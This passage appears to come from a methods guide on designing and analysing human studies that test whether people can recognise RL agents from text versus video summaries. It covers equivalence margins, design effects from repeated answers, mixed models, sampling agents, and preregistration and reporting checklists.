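With a margin of five points, the study would need nearly 1,300 people per group. A claim that text is at least as good as video needs only the first of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test, which would take about 230 people per group with a ten-point margin.

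Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the data, and a no-summary group helps them choose it. If video summaries raise accuracy by 15 points over no summary, a margin of 10 points would let them call a text equivalent to the videos even if it had lost two thirds of that benefit.

None of the three SySLLM trials would pass on its own with a ten-point margin, but their average would. Across the three agents, the group of 93 scored 2.1 points lower than the group of 99, with a 90% interval from −8.0 to 3.8, which lies inside the margin. This calculation treats each person's three answers as independent, but the average would still pass if the correlation between them were as high as about 0.39.

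The study gives reasonable evidence that the formats were similarly useful on average for these three agents. The evidence is weaker than a planned test would have given, because nobody set the margin in advance. The average also combines two differences in one direction with one in the other, so different formats could still suit different agents.

### When each person answers several times

The formulas above for comparing groups assume that every answer is independent. In most matching studies, each person does several trials, and someone who reads carefully is likely to do well in all of them. Their answers are partly repeats of the same evidence about that person. The design effect measures how much this matters:

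Design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here *k* is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

Hong calculated a confidence interval for the persona pilot as if its 900 answers, from 30 people, were independent. If the within-person correlation were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 900 answers would give about as much information as 370 independent ones. The interval would widen from 64.9–71.0% to roughly 63–73%. Nobody can calculate the actual correlation because the survey form kept only the share of people who chose each option. Hong recommends keeping each participant's responses in future studies.

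Ignoring repeated answers from the same person can make weak evidence look strong. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* analysed the same memory data in two ways. People picked out an old item from a set 64.9% of the time and a new item 61.1% of the time. Pooling all the answers gave a chi-square value of 14.80 for this difference (p < 0.001). Allowing for differences between people reduced it to 5.50 (p = 0.019). The difference was still significant, but a smaller one might not have been.

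The second analysis used a logistic mixed model, which is a good choice for matching studies too. It predicts the log odds of a correct answer by adding up several parts:

- an overall level of accuracy
- the effect of the format
- an adjustment for each person, since some are better at the task
- an adjustment for each agent, since some are easier to recognise
- an adjustment for how much the format matters for each agent.

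If each person uses both formats, the model should also let the effect of the format vary between people. It estimates how widely the adjustments vary and accounts for that variation in the uncertainty of the format effect. *Explanation Navigator* also used this kind of model to analyse how accurately people understood its explanations.

An ordinary logistic model allows predicted accuracy to fall to zero, but people who guess at random are still right about a third of the time. Researchers can correct this by modelling accuracy as 1/3 + 2/3 × *q*, where *q* is a probability from the logistic formula. The correction matters most when accuracy on some trials is close to chance. The easiest way to estimate power is usually to simulate a few thousand datasets with plausible values, fit the planned model to each, and count how often it detects the difference.

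### Agents are a sample too

The claim that people understand written summaries as well as videos is about agents in general. Recruiting more people makes the results for the agents tested more precise but adds no information about other agents.

Imagine that the true advantage of text over video varies between agents with a standard deviation of five points. Even if a study had unlimited participants and measured each agent's difference perfectly, its estimate of the average advantage would have these margins of error:

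| Agents in the study | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±12.4 points |
| 6 | ±5.2 points |
| 10 | ±3.6 points |
| 20 | ±2.3 points |

A sample of three agents gives imprecise results, partly because the average of three numbers is unstable and partly because three numbers give a poor estimate of how much agents vary. Treating the three SySLLM differences as a sample from a wider range of agents gives an average of −2.1 points, with an interval from about −21 to 17. The apparent equivalence within ten points therefore applies only to those three agents in that environment and can't support a general claim about text and video.

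The same reasoning applies to Hong's pilot, which used 30 traces. Accuracy varied so much between traces that another 30 could have given a noticeably different average. The interval for traces in general, estimated using a typical value for each published accuracy band, is roughly 59–77%, nearly three times as wide as the published one.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) planned its analysis on this basis. It compared automated scores for explanations with people's ratings, and its sample size was the number of explanations, not the number of raters. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study had 80% power only for large correlations of 0.5 or more. It acknowledges that detecting weaker correlations would take a larger sample, but argues that correlations below 0.3 would have little practical use.

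A study can use more agents without making sessions longer. With 12 agents, each participant can see six, and the software can vary which six. If training a dozen agents is too expensive, the researcher should report each agent's result separately and limit the conclusion to those agents. Adding a random effect for agents to the model doesn't solve the problem when there are only three, because three are too few to reliably estimate how much agents vary.

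### What to preregister and report

Preregistration means publishing the plan for a study, with a date, before collecting data. It lets readers see which comparisons the researchers intended to make. For a matching study, the plan should include:

- the main comparison, such as text against video averaged over all agents, and whether the aim is to find a difference or to show equivalence
- the smallest difference worth detecting, or the equivalence margin, in percentage points, with a reason for choosing it
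- the number of people, agents and trials per person, with the power calculation and the within-person correlation it assumes
- how the researchers chose the agents, distractors and clips, and which wider group of agents the results should apply to
- the statistical model, including what to do if it can't estimate one of its parts
- the rules for excluding participants and for stopping recruitment
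- how many tests the researchers will run and how they will correct for running several.

The final report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the analysis. Even basic facts are sometimes missing. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that had tested their explanations on people, and 13 of them didn't give the number of participants. A matching study should report:

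- the number of people assigned to each group, excluded from it and analysed
- the number who chose each option in every trial, separately for text, video and the control group
- accuracy for each agent and format, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated answers
- the difference between formats in percentage points, with its interval, whether or not it is significant
- how much the difference varied between agents
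- any departure from the plan, and which analyses the researchers thought of later
- the anonymous data, with one row for each answer and columns for the participant, summary, target, options, screen positions, choice and confidence.
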